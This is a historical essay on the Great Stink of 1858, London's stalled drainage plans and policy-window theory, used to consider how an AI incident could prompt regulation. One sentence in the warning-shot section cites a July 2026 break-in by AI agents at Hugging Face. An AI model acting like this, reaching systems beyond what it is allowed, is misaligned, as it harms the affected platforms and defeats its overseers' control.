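# The Great Stink of 1858 and what it suggests about making AI rules after a visible incident

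## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

The Great Stink occurred in the summer of 1858, when hot, dry weather lowered the Thames in London and left untreated sewage rotting on its banks, some of it beside the Houses of Parliament. Members complained that they could not use their library or committee rooms. On 2 August, eighteen days after the government brought in a bill, Parliament gave London the powers and the money for a main drainage system. The Metropolitan Board of Works, a London-wide authority created by an Act of 1855, was responsible for building it.

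Very little of this was new in 1858. The Board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had finished his plans in June 1856, with a highest cost estimate of about £2.4 million. In July 1857, engineers working for the government had proposed a longer scheme at more than £5.4 million. Nobody doubted that the river was foul. In 1855 the scientist Michael Faraday had dropped bits of white paper into it to see how cloudy it was, and had written to *The Times* about the result. After cholera killed more than 10,000 Londoners in 1853 and 1854, London got a new authority but no new main sewers, and Parliament acted only after the stench of the summer of 1858.

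The usual explanation is that the sewers seemed too expensive until the Great Stink. That may be right, but unwillingness to pay was not the only obstacle. Until August 1858, the Board's drainage plans also needed the approval of a government minister, the First Commissioner of Works. Did the crisis create the will to pay, or did it remove some other obstacle? If the problem was money, we should find ministers or taxpayers refusing the sum before 1858, then accepting in the Act a cost they had earlier rejected. If it was something else, we should find earlier disputes over, say, where the sewage would go or who made the final decision, and an Act that settled them. A mixture of the two is possible, and would be harder to draw lessons from.

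Anyone who expects an AI incident to produce law as the Great Stink did needs to know whether the Stink made lawmakers willing to spend money or ended a dispute over who had authority. Willingness to spend will help almost any costly proposal, but ending a dispute over authority helps only a proposal that the dispute was blocking.

A cesspool was a pit that held a household's waste, and London had about 200,000 of them in the 1850s. A sewer carries waste away with water, and its outfall is the point where it empties into a river. London's existing sewers emptied into the Thames in the middle of the city. Bazalgette planned a set of intercepting sewers, large sewers that would run east across the existing ones and catch their contents before they reached the river. The outfalls would then be near people who lived further down the Thames. Authorities paid for such works by levying a rate, a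 local property tax set in pence per pound of a building's assessed annual value. A threepenny rate on a house assessed at £40 a year came to 120 pence, or ten shillings.

Most Victorians also held the miasma theory, the mistaken belief that people catch diseases such as cholera by breathing foul air. The physician John Snow had argued in 1849 that cholera spreads through water, but few took any notice. In the summer of 1858, a member of Parliament who believed the miasma theory would have thought that the smell itself killed people and that a handkerchief over his nose helped protect him.

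### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard tool for asking why a proposal passes at one moment and not at another. He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon treated politicians noticing a problem, officials working out the options and politicians choosing as three separate streams, which can run in any order and must meet before policy changes much. He rejected the view that they happen in that fixed order.

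The problem stream is the set of conditions that compete for lawmakers' attention. Statistics and reports on how existing programmes are doing can draw attention to one of these conditions, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note in *During Disaster* that they are often too weak to do so without a crisis.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, officials and interest groups circulate and rework, often for years, in a process Kingdon called softening. A proposal tends to survive if specialists think it would work and find it acceptable, its expected cost is tolerable, the public could live with it, and elected politicians are likely to be receptive. Cost is only one of these five criteria, so it may not be the only reason a plan failed.

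The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the national mood to be. Often it takes a change of government to give lawmakers a motive to act. Britain's government changed in February 1858, so the smell was not the only change that year that might have led Parliament to act.

When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal that could not previously pass has a real chance of becoming law. A person or group, which Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, has to join the streams by keeping a proposal ready and attaching it to a problem when the chance comes. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention moves on faster than anyone can design a serious policy from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Whether attention lasts may also depend on lawmakers knowing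 that a solution is available.

Most windows close before anyone uses them. The Commons Library (an online collection for campaigners, not the parliamentary library) summarises Kingdon's reasons: the crisis passes, the problem looks fixed, a key person leaves, or people decide that the effort is going nowhere. A window also closes when no single alternative emerges. This bears directly on London, which by the end of 1857 had two schemes that differed in cost by more than £3 million. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

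Kingdon was describing Washington, where power is scattered. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that his model looks less suited to Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament, although researchers had applied it there dozens of times by 2014. Critics also complain that researchers use its terms loosely, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Applying the model to a historical case also risks circularity, because one can conclude that the streams met simply because the Act passed. The model helps only if one can identify which streams lacked something before the summer of 1858, and what they lacked, and then check whether events that summer supplied it.

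### Focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's own experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997, and his version is now the usual one. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards.

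The Great Stink fits most of this definition well. The harm fell on one city, and lawmakers learned of it as the public did, by smelling it. It fits less well on suddenness, because the river had been getting worse for years, and in 1857 the government was already pouring lime into it to reduce the smell. DeLeo and colleagues argue that slow, long crises fit the definition badly. Their case is COVID-19, which took over the agenda of the US Congress without being sudden or, to experts, unexpected. But they allow that a problem which gets worse fast enough can force its way onto the agenda much as a disaster does. They also cite research suggesting that windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem and seldom after a single event. The summer of 1858 is probably best understood as one bad summer on top of several others. It was also a case of Kingdon's third kind, personal experience,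 which Birkland would now leave out of the definition.

Birkland (2019) argues in a working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that such an event can help to break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but does not create new policy by itself. Nor does an event reliably lead lawmakers to address its causes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a package of criminal-justice and intelligence powers. The political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after they happened and reported in 2004, well after the main laws had passed. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress did address those weaknesses, but it also passed a long list of other aviation measures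 that specialists already had ready.

### The attention cycle

Birkland's account leaves open how long the attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle of attention in American public life. At first a bad condition exists, but only experts and a few interested groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event brings what Downs called "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much money a solution would take, and that some people would have to give something up, because part of the problem usually comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. In the last stage the issue gets little attention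 apart from occasional revivals, but any agencies and programmes created while interest was high almost always survive.

Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and don't stay exciting for long. Sewage in the Thames only partly fits this description. It troubled a whole city rather than a minority, and it was impossible to ignore during the heat, but the heat was temporary. Downs also made an exception for problems that technology can relieve without anyone losing much except money. Main drainage looks like that kind of remedy, at least for people who did not live near the new outfalls.

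Downs had based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in data. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but in the areas they could compare, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Counting reorganisations is only a rough measure of policy, but the pattern fits their main criticism of Downs, which is that he left it unclear whether people realise the cost before or after the government has chosen a policy. If they realise it afterwards, an agency with staff and a budget already exists, and it continues after the public loses interest.

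### Ready plans and unready ones

These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens to a plan that is ready when a crisis comes. On Kingdon's account, a ready plan passes if someone attaches it to the crisis and the politics allow it, and the resulting law should look much like the plan. To be ready, the plan must not only be written down but also have been through the softening process, and there must be a single plan rather than several competing ones. By that standard, it is doubtful that London had a ready plan.

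Birkland argues that an event can do the most good when a plan is ready but blocked, because the event may break the deadlock. When there is no plan, the event sets off a rush of explanations and proposals, few of which get far. Opponents know this and can delay action until the alarm has worn off and people start talking about costs, a stage that Downs also describes.

On Downs's account, the moment when people learn the price matters most. If a plan isn't ready, its drafters are still working out the cost when enthusiasm starts to fade, whereas a ready plan can become law while people are still alarmed. London fits this account awkwardly, because the realisation of cost came before the alarm. The price had been circulating for two years when the smell reached its worst. If cost had been the obstacle, the summer gave the Board a few weeks in which members might vote for a sum they would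 otherwise refuse, and we would expect some second thoughts once the weather cooled. If the Act removed some other obstacle, there is less reason to expect regret.

### Warning shots, fire alarms and warning signs

People who write about AI risk use several terms for events of this kind, and use them inconsistently. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects several definitions. The strictest, from the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more worried about the next catastrophe. A warning sign is any event that raises concern about such a risk, whether or not the event itself does much harm. "Fire alarm" comes from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and means something that creates "common knowledge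 that action is now due and socially acceptable", so that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it.

For a question about law-making, the useful meaning of "warning shot" is an AI incident that reveals a larger danger without itself being the catastrophe. This is broader than the strict sense, which would exclude almost everything short of mass death. It is narrower than the loose sense, which AI Impacts notes some writers use as a synonym for "warning sign".

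A visible incident is an AI-related harm or near miss that the public and lawmakers know of and attribute to an AI system. It need not be a warning shot. If a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, the incident could be highly visible and lead to a law about chatbots and children without making anyone more worried about the most capable models. To prompt rules for frontier developers, the companies that train those models, a visible incident has to be at least a warning sign. To open a policy window, it probably also has to work as a fire alarm. The Great Stink seems closest to a fire alarm, because people learned almost nothing new about the river from it but found it very hard to go on sitting beside the river as if nothing were wrong.

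The cause of an AI incident may be harder to identify than the source of the smell in 1858, which was obvious. A near miss, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is easier to argue about. Birkland recounts that after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did no visible damage, the industry presented the accident as a success for its layers of safety equipment.

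## Before 1856: drainage plans, cholera epidemics and no main sewer

People sometimes claim that proposals to modernise London's sewers already existed in the early 1700s but were stopped by their cost. They cite a paper that Javier Abellán wrote for a conference of Spanish economic historians in 2017. The claim appears to have no primary source, and those who repeat it name no proposer, quote no estimate and cite no refusal. Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, begins his history of the drains in the Middle Ages and reaches the 1820s without mentioning a plan for new sewers across the whole city.

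One early proposal survives, printed in full in *On the main drainage of London*, a lecture Bazalgette gave in 1865. In April 1678 the architect Christopher Wren suggested letting water from the King's canal into the middle of a new sewer in Westminster, so that it would run out both ways and scour the whole length. The canal would drop by about four inches and refill with the tide. Wren thought this would cost less than the existing method of cleaning, and the Westminster sewer commissioners ordered the drafting of a decree.

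The story is also doubtful because sewers in 1700 were for rainwater, and until about 1815 it was an offence to put household sewage into them. Anyone proposing a main sewer for household waste would also have had to propose legalising the offence. The City, the old square mile at the centre of London, did not lack money for drains either, since from 1671 its commissioners could tax every house for them (Weinstein, 1991, *New Urban Demands in Early Modern London*). A lecturer at Gresham College later congratulated Wren on the rebuilt City, calling it the healthiest in the world, partly because of its sewers. The early-1700s claim is best dropped unless somebody finds a document to support it.

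The first large estimate of the 1830s was for clean water. The engineer Thomas Telford wanted to bring in unpolluted supplies from outside London for £1,177,840. A parliamentary committee considered the matter in 1834, but nothing followed.

### How the Thames became a sewer

The old system depended on nearby farms. Nightsoil men emptied the cesspools and sold the contents to farmers. London's population grew from 959,000 in 1801 to 2,362,000 in 1851, and the farms moved further away. After 1847 farmers could buy guano from South America, and the market for nightsoil, which had sold for half a crown a load, collapsed. Poor families could not afford the shilling or so it cost to empty a cesspool. In the early 1840s, a surveyor found two houses whose cellars were three feet deep in cesspool overflow.

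Water closets added to the strain on London's cesspools by sending gallons of water into pits meant for small quantities of waste. A London builder estimated in 1844 that the number of closets had grown tenfold in twenty years. Between 1850 and 1856, the average house's daily water use rose from 160 gallons to 244, and the city's total rose from 43 million gallons to about 80 million. Householders had begun running overflow drains from their cesspools into the sewers, which the law now allowed.

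Eight commissions managed London's sewers under a statute of 1531 and a tangle of local Acts. Each hired its own officers and chose the shapes and levels of its own sewers. At the boundaries, large sewers emptied into smaller ones, and egg-shaped sewers with the narrow end down met others with the narrow end up. When the Holborn and Finsbury commissioners enlarged their sewers, which drained through the City, the City's sewers could not carry the flow. After rain, sewage backed up through the drains into houses near the river. A commission could therefore flood its neighbours by improving its own sewers, and none of the eight had any duty to consult the others.

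In late 1847 the government put the same 23 people in charge of seven of London's eight sewer districts, replacing 1,065 commissioners. An Act of 1848 merged the seven districts under a single Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, while the City of London kept its own commission. The new commissioners could order the owner of an existing house to connect it to a sewer. Bazalgette dates compulsory drainage to an Act of 1847, but Halliday finds the power over existing houses in the Act of 1848. In about six years the commissioners abolished some 30,000 cesspools, and all the waste went into the Thames instead.

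Many sewer outlets could discharge only around low tide. The rising tide then carried the sewage back up through the city before the ebb took it down. The commissioners also had the sewers flushed. Their engineers reported washing 29,000 cubic yards of filth into the Thames in the spring of 1848, and 80,000 between that September and the following February. *The Times* summed up the policy as "no filth in the sewers, all in the river". Several water companies still drew their supply from the same stretch of river.

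The commissioners knew they were polluting the Thames, but thought better drainage justified it. Edwin Chadwick, the barrister and civil servant whose ideas dominated the early commissions, wanted to clean the house first, then the street and lastly the river. Bazalgette, who would later build the intercepting sewers, took the same view in 1853, when he was the Commission's chief engineer. He told a committee of MPs that people came to every meeting to complain about the lack of drains, and that he could remember only one complaint about sewage in the Thames. "I think that evil has been very much exaggerated," he said. He wanted another thousand miles of drains before anybody spent money on the river.

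### The plans and their prices

Engineers had nevertheless been designing such sewers. In 1834 a parliamentary committee examined a scheme by the painter John Martin to collect London's sewage in "Grand Receptacles" beside two canals and sell it to farmers. Halliday thinks the scheme, apart from the farming, had much in common with what Bazalgette eventually built. No public body existed that could have carried it out, so its price hardly mattered. An 1839 bill would have created one with authority over both the City and the suburbs, but Parliament dropped it after the first reading. Halliday suspects this was because the City opposed it.

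By 1849 the Metropolitan Commission had two rival plans from its own staff. Henry Austin, its consulting engineer, proposed collecting the sewage in four reservoirs and pumping it from Belgravia to farmland. He promised that this would cost 30 percent less than the best arrangement possible under the existing system, assuming the buyers of the sewage paid for the pumping. John Phillips, the chief surveyor, designed a tunnel sewer nineteen and a half miles long, from Twickenham to the marshes at Plumstead, which would cross the Thames eleven times. He estimated its cost at £634,991 12s 10d. He also expected to earn money from the sewage. Victorians had great faith in this idea, which made almost every estimate of the period too optimistic.

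The commissioners could not choose a scheme, so they invited engineers at large to submit their own, and received 137. Bazalgette's lecture gives the number as 116, which matches the number of entries that he and a colleague sorted into seven classes. The other 21 were too vague to classify, including one that the commissioners called "a long, unconnected and unintelligible paper". Several engineers wanted to move the sewage by rail. The judges liked J. B. M'Clean's intercepting sewer best, but it left out the north bank between Charing Cross and Shadwell, and they would not recommend any entry as a whole.

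The commissioners then asked their new engineer, Frank Forster, to design a scheme himself. He finished the southern half in August 1850 and the northern half in January 1851. *London Labour and the London Poor*, by the journalist Mayhew, described it for the general public. North of the river, a high-level sewer would drain the upper districts by gravity, and a low-level one would drain the land near the Thames. The two sewers would meet at the River Lea in the east, where steam engines would lift the low-level sewage to join the rest. Two parallel sewers would then carry everything to a reservoir at Barking Creek. Operators would hold it there while the tide rose and release it in the first three hours of the ebb, so that none came back to London. In very heavy rain, the surplus would still escape through some of the old outlets.

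Forster estimated that the northern half would cost £1,080,000, or about nine shillings per Londoner. This excluded land for the pumping station and compensation to owners along the route.

John Morewood's Great London Drainage Company, a private firm, proposed to avoid the expense by building two tunnel sewers, one on each side of the river, and selling the contents as manure. Ratepayers would guarantee the investors 3 percent a year on £1 million, or £30,000, and receive a share of any profits. MPs examined the company's bill in 1853 and rejected it.

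In 1854 Bazalgette and William Haywood, the City's engineer, produced a revised version of Forster's plan. Two eminent engineers, William Cubitt and Robert Stephenson, reviewed it and recommended that the Commission adopt it. Cubitt wrote that the drawings and estimate were detailed enough for any competent person to work out what a contract should cost. London now had one plan with strong professional backing, which it had not had in 1849.

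### Six commissions

The Metropolitan Commission of Sewers was a series of six bodies. The dates below are Halliday's, but Bazalgette puts the fourth commission in 1851, perhaps because the commissioners resigned that year and the government reappointed them.

| Commission | In office | Main plan before it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1847 to end of 1848 | None; it ordered a survey | The government enlarged it |
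| Second | January to autumn 1849 | Austin's against Phillips's | The minister removed both factions |
| Third | October 1849 to June 1852 | Forster's | It resigned for lack of revenue |
| Fourth | July to October 1852 | Forster's against a member's own | It could not agree |
| Fifth | Late 1852 to 1854 | Bazalgette and Haywood's | It resigned after the Home Secretary listened to critics of the plan |
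| Sixth | November 1854 to end of 1855 | Forster's, for the south side | The Metropolitan Board of Works replaced it |

Money was a real obstacle. The sewer rate brought in about £200,000 a year, so the northern half of Forster's plan would have taken more than five years of the Commission's entire income, leaving nothing for repairs or local drains. In January 1853 the chairman, Richard Jebb, put these figures to the Home Secretary, Lord Palmerston. In October he wrote again that the commissioners were nearly ready to sign a contract for part of the high-level sewer but had failed to raise a loan secured on the rate. Palmerston did little to help. Fisher, Cotton and Reed (2006) also conclude in *Public health reform* that the Commission could not levy enough tax to solve the problem.

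But the difficulty here was borrowing, rather than an unwillingness to pay a million pounds. The Commission had a plan it wanted to carry out and a rate it could pledge, but investors would not lend. They had some reason to be wary, since the law gave each commission a life of two years and most had not lasted that long. The commissioners had also damaged their reputation with the only part of Forster's line they started, a sewer under Victoria Street in Westminster. The contracts were for £12,300, but after quicksand, bad workmanship, collapses and damage to nearby buildings, the final bill was £54,866. A permanent body with firmer powers to borrow might have raised the money from the same ratepayers.

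Even with a loan, the commissioners would have faced a legal obstacle. The sixth commission resolved in January 1855 to start work on the south side, then discovered that it had no power to buy land outside its own area, and the planned outfall at Plumstead was outside it. Nobody seems to have noticed this problem in the years since Forster had drawn the plan.

The commissioners also quarrelled. Chadwick had a majority for Austin's plan in 1849, and Phillips responded by openly attacking the commissioners for fussing over pipe sizes when London needed an outfall. *The Times*, whose proprietor was a commissioner on the losing side, joined the attack. Chadwick's party tried to hold meetings without their opponents. In 1852 Captain Vetch, an army engineer on the commission, promoted his own scheme against Forster's. Forster's health failed, and he died that year. His obituary in the engineers'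 journal blamed the lack of support from the board he served.

A dispute about what a sewer should carry stopped the 1854 plan. Chadwick was by then on the General Board of Health, a national body Parliament had created in 1848. He wanted small pipes for sewage and separate channels for rain, because a combined system would cost more and would dilute the sewage until farmers had little use for it. Palmerston took these objections seriously, and the commissioners resigned. Stephenson and Cubitt's approval had settled the matter for most engineers, but the softening, in Kingdon's terms, was incomplete because another part of government could still object and Palmerston listened.

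### Three epidemics

Cholera reached London three times in these years. Halliday gives 6,536 deaths for the outbreak of 1831–32, 14,137 for 1848–49 and 10,738 for 1853–54, a total of 31,411. In 1849, the worst year, it killed roughly one Londoner in 170. Bazalgette gives higher figures, 18,036 for 1849 and "nearly 20,000" for 1854, and neither man explains the difference. Bazalgette may have included deaths that doctors attributed to diarrhoea, which could easily account for the extra 3,899 in 1849. This is less likely to explain his 1854 figure, which is almost double Halliday's and may cover a larger area or simply be a mistake. Halliday's numbers, taken from a Victorian history of epidemics, seem more reliable. On either count, cholera did far more harm than the smell of 1858.

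The obvious explanation for why cholera did not lead to a main sewer is that its cause was unknown. *The Lancet*, the leading medical journal, admitted in 1853 that doctors knew nothing and were "at sea in a whirlpool of conjecture". In 1849 *The Times* had reviewed theories including vapours from the earth, atmospheric electricity and a shortage of ozone, and had found no solid foundation for the idea that sewers and graveyards were to blame.

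Most sanitary reformers held the miasma theory, so they first drained the cellars and back courts, where the air was worst. The theory also supported building intercepting sewers, because the river stank, but the reformers gave that work lower priority. Draining the houses seemed to work. Bazalgette recalled that the places where cholera had been worst became free of it once they had proper drains. Each outbreak therefore strengthened the case for connecting more houses, which put more sewage into the Thames. Chadwick pressed for the flushing of 1849 specifically to fight the epidemic, and that also made the river worse.

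Ratepayers' reluctance to spend may also explain the delay. In Birmingham, some time before 1861, they voted by 3,402 to 170 to refuse the council power to borrow for a sewerage scheme. They changed their minds in 1861, by 6,351 to 3,802, after a local landowner had obtained an injunction to stop the council polluting the River Tame. Councillors elsewhere were also reluctant. When a reform society asked in 1848 whether Canterbury's councillors understood the link between bad drains and disease, it was told that a few did, but that most opposed public spending for any purpose. Reformers answered that disease already cost ratepayers money, because the parish had to support a "cholera widow" for years when a drain might have kept her husband alive and earning.

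It is hard to draw conclusions about London from the Birmingham vote. London's ratepayers never had such a poll, because the Crown appointed the sewer commissioners, who levied the rate without asking anyone. Ratepayers could put pressure on the commissioners through MPs and through the vestries, the parish bodies that ran most of local government and prided themselves on low rates, but they could not vote a main sewer down. They resented having no say in the rate at least as much as the rate itself.

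That resentment was part of a wider hostility to central power. In 1849 the barrister Joshua Toulmin Smith published 380 pages arguing that government by commission was illegal, with the sewer commissioners as one of his best examples. *The Economist* had opposed the Public Health Act in 1848, arguing that "suffering and evil are nature's admonitions". When the Bishop of London led a deputation to ask for reform in 1850, the Prime Minister, Lord John Russell, said the city was naturally and properly suspicious of interference with local rights. Russell was himself an MP for the City of London, and its Lord Mayor had once warned him that he might lose his seat if he touched its privileges.

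By 1853, according to one of the later commissioners, there was strong opposition to letting a small body of Crown appointees carry out such large and expensive works. The government gave way by adding a member for each London borough to the sixth commission, which changed who would spend the money but did not reduce the price of the works.

Chadwick's career shows how personal the quarrel over power had become. His 1842 report on the living conditions of the labouring population, which he claimed had sold 20,000 copies, had made sanitation a national question. He often said that qualified officials should run public health and that elected local bodies would do it badly. In September 1849, with cholera still in London, the responsible minister told him that no leading figure in the sewer disputes could serve on the next commission. He lost his place on the General Board of Health in 1854,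 the year of the next big outbreak. Sir Benjamin Hall, who had led the opposition to him in the Commons, later wrote the law that replaced the commissions.

Chadwick's fall only partly explains why reform failed. He had done more than anyone to get the single Commission created, but he was as much an obstacle to the 1854 plan as the people who disliked him. Both times, he was removed during or close to an epidemic, when public attention should have been most useful to a policy entrepreneur. Each time, politicians used the moment to settle who should be in charge.

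The epidemics did produce some lasting changes. The approach of cholera helped to produce an Act of 1846, known as the Cholera Bill, which officials used in 1848 and 1849 to make owners clean and whitewash infected houses. Fear of the disease was also a reason for the merger of the sewer districts, although the sanitary movement was already pressing for it and the worst of the deaths came later. The new commissioners spent £23,630 on the first full survey of London's levels, which engineers needed to design intercepting sewers. In 1852, after the second epidemic, Parliament gave the water companies three years to move their intakes above the tidal part of the river. That probably saved more lives than any sewer of the period, though few people at the time would have said so. Soon after the third epidemic ended, Parliament passed the Act of 1855, which gave London a permanent authority with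 power to raise and borrow money for main drainage.

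## January 1856 to May 1858: why the Board's plan stalled

The Metropolitan Board of Works took office on 1 January 1856. Ministers had appointed the sewer commissioners, but London's vestries and district boards chose the Board's 45 members. The members chose a draper named John Thwaites as their chairman and kept Bazalgette as engineer. Lord Ebrington, an MP who disliked Bazalgette's views on pipe sewers, had told the Commons in August 1855 that he rejoiced to think the new law would end Bazalgette's employment.

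In February the Board asked Bazalgette for a plan as soon as possible, and on 3 June it sent his plan to the First Commissioner of Works, Sir Benjamin Hall. Bazalgette claimed little originality for it, as he had read nearly all the earlier schemes and taken what suited each district. London now had a design and a permanent authority to build it, yet two years later the Board had not started.

### What the Act gave the Board and what it withheld

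Section 135 of the *Metropolis Management Act 1855* required the Board to make whatever sewers it thought necessary to keep all or any part of London's sewage from entering the Thames "in or near the Metropolis", and to finish by the end of 1860. Parliament also let the Board carry its sewers through land outside London, which closed the legal gap that had stopped the last sewer commission. The metropolis was the area of the 1851 census districts, about 122 square miles, but section 135 did not specify what distance from it counted as "near".

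Section 136 removed much of this freedom. The Board could not begin work on the intercepting sewers until the First Commissioner had approved the plan and the estimate. The section did not specify the grounds on which he could refuse or how to settle a disagreement. A later clause required his approval for improvements costing more than £50,000, and Parliament's for those above £100,000. That clause was mainly about streets, so it may not have covered sewers, but Hall reminded the Board of the £50,000 limit in March 1856.

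Parliament kept these powers because some members feared the Board would become a rival. Halliday reports that Ebrington expected it to be a "local Parliament" that would discuss politics instead of sewers. Few other members took much interest in the bill. Five spoke in the first debate, and only 25 were present during one committee sitting in July 1855.

The Board could levy rates without any fixed limit and borrow on the security of them. But it had to charge each district according to the benefit the district received, and ratepayers could appeal to the magistrates if they thought they were paying for somebody else's sewer. Borrowing was also difficult, as Benjamin Disraeli, who became Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1858, explained to the Commons that July. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that a rate existed only for a single year, so the Board could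 raise only a small sum on it, at high interest. Most of the institutions with large amounts to lend also had rules against lending on that kind of security. Clause 141 of Hall's 1855 bill was meant to deal with this, but the opposition had forced him to remove it.

Borrowing would have greatly reduced what ratepayers owed each year. According to Hansard, Hall put the assessed value of London's property at £9,964,348 in March 1855, so each penny in the pound on the rate would raise about £41,500 a year. To pay £2.4 million out of rates between the middle of 1856 and the end of 1860, the Board would have needed more than a shilling in the pound every year. A forty-year loan at 4 percent would have reduced that to just under threepence.

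### Three plans and three refusals

Bazalgette's first plan had three main sewers north of the river, emptying at Barking, and two south of it, emptying at Plumstead marshes. Like his predecessor, Frank Forster, he meant to release the sewage around high water.

Forster had studied the tides in 1851 by putting a float into the river at Barking Creek and noting where it was at each high water. While the tides were strengthening towards the springs, the strongest tides of the fortnight, the float moved upriver about a mile a day. As they weakened towards the neaps, it moved downriver about two miles a day. Over a fortnight, it moved a net five to seven miles towards the sea. Bazalgette concluded from these experiments that releasing sewage at high water instead of low water was as good as building another twelve miles of sewer.

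But one float, which Forster released at the lowest neap tides in August 1851, travelled more than six miles above Barking Creek in six days before it turned back. Woolwich and Greenwich, both inside the metropolis, are upstream of the creek. Sewage from Barking would reach the sea eventually, but the tide might carry some of it into London first.

Hall wanted his own figures, so he asked the First Lord of the Admiralty for somebody who knew the river, and the Admiralty sent Captain Burstal of the Royal Navy. Burstal reported on 30 June 1856. According to him, sewage released at Plumstead two hours before high water would be at East India Dock two and a half hours later. Hall returned the plan on 2 July. He also pointed out in his letter that the plan discharged sewage inside the metropolis, so to proceed with it he would have to ask Parliament to repeal part of an Act it had passed less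 than a year before. Hansard records that on 14 July he told the Commons the plan would keep the sewage "oscillating between Plumstead and the metropolis".

The Board took four months to reply. In July its members split fourteen to fourteen over whether Bazalgette should study a southern outfall below Erith, further downriver, and Thwaites carried the motion with his casting vote. Another motion proposed sending the southern sewage through a tunnel under the Thames to Mucking Creek in Essex, twenty miles beyond the boundary. In October the Board voted 24 to 6 for plan B, which moved the outfalls to just outside the metropolis. The members added that an outfall below Gravesend would cost between one and two million pounds more, and that this money would be spent to satisfy people in Kent and Essex. They said the Board would gladly build the longer sewer if the government wanted it and paid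 for it.

Hall received plan B on 5 November and had rejected it by 12 November. The outfalls were now outside the boundary, but Burstal advised that the incoming tide would still carry the sewage back across it. Hall therefore relied more on the "spirit of the statute" than on its wording.

Later that month Hall met Thwaites and Bazalgette, and Burstal named the nearest outfalls he thought safe. These were Rainham Creek on the north bank, five-eighths of a mile beyond the outfall in plan B, and a point above Erith on the south bank, one mile beyond. Hall and the Board were by then about a mile apart. Hall promised to accept those points and agreed to go with the Board to ask the Chancellor of the Exchequer for wider borrowing powers. Meanwhile, the contractor Sir Samuel Morton Peto offered to build a sewer all the way to the North Sea for £1.6 million and rent it to the Board for £64,000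 a year, or 4 percent of the cost.

On 22 December the Board submitted its third plan, B*, with outfalls where Burstal had suggested. Nine days later Hall referred it to three engineers and told them to propose a better scheme if they could think of one.

### The referees' scheme and the Board's reply

The referees were Captain Douglas Galton of the Royal Engineers; James Simpson, who worked for two London water companies; and Thomas Blackwell, engineer to the Kennet and Avon canal. Their report, dated 31 July 1857, was about 500 pages long.

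The referees thought Bazalgette's sewers were far too small. He had provided for 69 million cubic feet of liquid a day, and they wanted room for 211 million. They expected more people and more waste from each person, but these account for less than a tenth of the gap. The rest was rain, because they allowed for two-fifths of an inch a day everywhere, against Bazalgette's quarter-inch in town and eighth of an inch in the suburbs, and planned to drain a larger area. They warned that in wet weather his system would often spill into the river. Bazalgette accepted some spilling, since he thought it uneconomic to build for rare storms and expected the rain to dilute the sewage.

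The referees also rejected the outfalls in B*. They expected the tide to bring sewage back from Erith and thought an outfall there would harm the health of the district. They proposed Sea Reach, near the mouth of the river, as the only stretch that fully met the requirements. Two open channels would carry the sewage there across the marshes. The extra distance used up so much of the fall that the channels could empty only at low tide, so the sewage would first move back towards London.

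| Plan | Date | Outfalls | Estimated cost | Outcome by May 1858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | June 1856 | Barking; Plumstead marshes | £2.14–2.41 million | Hall refused it in July 1856 |
| Plan B | November 1856 | Just outside the boundary | Same range | Hall refused it within a week |
| Plan B* | December 1856 | Rainham Creek; Erith Creek | Same range | Hall returned it in July 1857 |
| Referees' scheme | July 1857 | Sea Reach, at Mucking and Higham Creek | £5.44 million | The Board objected |
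| Bidder, Hawksley and Bazalgette's plan | April 1858 | Barking Creek; Crossness | About £3 million, as Disraeli put it in July 1858 | No decision |

Halliday gives only one cost range for the Board's first three plans together, £2,135,196 to £2,413,376. John Locke, the member for Southwark, cited a much larger figure in the Commons in July 1858. He said that when Hall suggested taking the sewage further, the head of the Board had answered that it would cost £11 million, twice the referees' estimate. Locke was repeating a conversation between others in order to attack the bill. He also claimed, wrongly, that the Board had always put its own works at five or six million, so he may have been confusing the schemes. The £11 million is poor evidence of what any plan would have cost, though it suggests how alarming the longer sewer could be made to sound.

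Thwaites and Bazalgette took the Board's objections to Hall on 5 November 1857. They complained that the channels were open, that Sea Reach was much further than Burstal had said was necessary, and that the scheme drained places outside the metropolis. Hall gave way on the first point at once. On the second, according to Hansard, he quoted Thwaites as saying that "it is impossible to deny that Sea Reach is the best point of outfall". They could not agree on the third. The Board believed it was responsible only for sewage that Londoners produced, while Hall thought it should intercept everything that reached the Thames within its area, wherever it came from.

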